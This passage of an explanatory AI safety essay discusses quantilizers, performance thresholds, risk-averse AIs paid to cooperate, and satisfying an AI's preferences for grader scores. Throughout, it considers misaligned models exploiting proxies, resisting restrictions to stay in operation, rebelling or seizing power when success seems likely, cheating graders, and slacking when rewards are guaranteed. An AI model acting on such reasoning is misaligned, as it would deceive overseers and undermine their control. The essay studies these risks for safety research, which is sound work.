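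Rescaling is correct if the agent's estimates are correct, but in experiments it was less stable than subtraction. Standard Q-learning works as long as the best action has the highest estimate, even if the estimates are inaccurate. But rescaling needs three accurate estimates, and in the original version each depended on the others.

The estimates were also too low early in training, so the agent treated its target as hard to reach and chose maximizing actions. It overshot, and later learned to compensate by avoiding reward near the end of each run. Its average was then about right, but it still maximized for part of the time. An agent that underestimates its own performance may therefore be far from mild.

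A later version learned its upper and lower estimates separately. With a million training steps, rescaling caught up with subtraction on the slot machines and in a simple boat race, but the method still did badly in an empty grid where the agent only had to reach the exit. These small, early experiments don't show whether the approach could work for a large model.

### Who chooses the threshold?

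Someone also has to decide how much performance is enough. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether a quantilizing agent could adjust its own cutoff as it learns about its environment. Until someone solves that problem, developers, customers or regulators will have to choose the cutoff, and most of them will see the proxy score more clearly than the risk.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The four-action example shows how misleading the knob can be. Suppose again that the exploit is really worth −10, and a developer raises the threshold for the tilted policy:

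| Threshold | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or lower | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.28 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | −0.2 |

The first increase in the threshold does help, which would encourage the developer to try another. A company would have more reason to raise its threshold if its competitors used higher ones. It could resist more easily if it had to justify each increase with evidence about true performance, but that evidence is expensive to collect and might never include a rare disaster.

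### Training towards a threshold

Even a well-chosen threshold in training may not become the model's own aim. If training gives full reward to any answer that scores at least 90, a model that aims for 90 and then stops gets the same reward as one that always tries for 100. Penalizing scores above 90 would separate the two, but it might also produce a model that does everything it can to score exactly 90, like the agent that uses all its resources to make sure it has 1,000 paperclips.

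*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that trained models never match their training objective perfectly, because of errors in approximation, estimation and optimization. It also argues that strong pressure for performance favors behaviors like staying in operation and resisting restrictions, since these give the model more ways to score well. A threshold would reduce that pressure once the model had passed it, but it wouldn't remove habits the model had learned before then.

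Best-of-n avoids part of this problem because its cap on probability ratios is outside the model and holds whatever the model is aiming for. But if the model has harmful aims of its own, γ is no longer safe.

### Paying AIs not to take risks

Some researchers would rather shape what an AI wants. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If it were misaligned, it might prefer a reliable, modest payment to a risky rebellion.

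For example, suppose an AI values x dollars at 1 − exp(−x/50). A sure $150 is worth 0.95 to it, and no fortune is worth more than 1. Suppose also that people reliably pay it $150 to cooperate, and that it gets nothing if it rebels and fails. It will then rebel only if its chance of success is above 95%. An AI that valued every dollar equally would give up the $150 for a one-in-a-million chance of $1 billion.

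A risk-averse AI still maximizes its expected utility, like the car-painting agent with a capped utility, so it isn't a mild optimizer. Risk aversion also stops helping once an AI can be almost sure of seizing power successfully, as Forethought acknowledges.

One reader worried that people would then get no warning from failed rebellions before a successful one. The reply was that an AI could sell evidence of its own misalignment, which would warn people without damage. In the same discussion, one of the proposal's authors called training a quantilizer an open problem.

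Developers can train an AI to be risk-averse only on small gambles, but its caution has to carry over to astronomically large ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) studies this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to be cautious when the stakes are low. But researchers can't offer a model real control over astronomical resources, so such tests have to rely on hypothetical choices. A capable AI might choose differently if it believed the stakes were real.

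### Would a satisfied AI try less hard?

A related proposal is to satisfy an AI's preferences when doing so takes few resources. For instance, training might produce a model that seeks high scores from its grader. Developers could promise it a nearly perfect score on every task unless they catch it undermining them, with a small bonus for good work. The model would then have little to gain from cheating or taking control.

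The agent might also have little reason to make an effort. Suppose extra work raises its chance of success from 60% to 90%, and it dislikes the work as much as losing 0.1 points of reward. If success earns 1 point, the work adds 0.3 points on average, so it is worth doing. If the agent gets 0.95 points for cooperating and only 0.05 more for success, the work adds just 0.015 points on average, so the agent stops early. A performance threshold is designed to have a similar effect.

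Supporters of the proposal think that satisfying a model's desire for a high score might improve its work on tasks that are hard to check, such as safety research. The model would have less reason to make bad work look good, so any genuine motivation to help would have more influence on its behavior. This depends on the model's other motivations. If it is motivated mostly by its score but also has some desire for long-term power, satisfying the desire for a high score could leave the desire for power as the main influence on its behavior.

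Developers could test whether a satisfied model does worse on tasks they can check, and if so, train it a little more to restore its effort. But that training might also make the model harder to satisfy, by making it care more about the bonus or less about losing the guaranteed payment.
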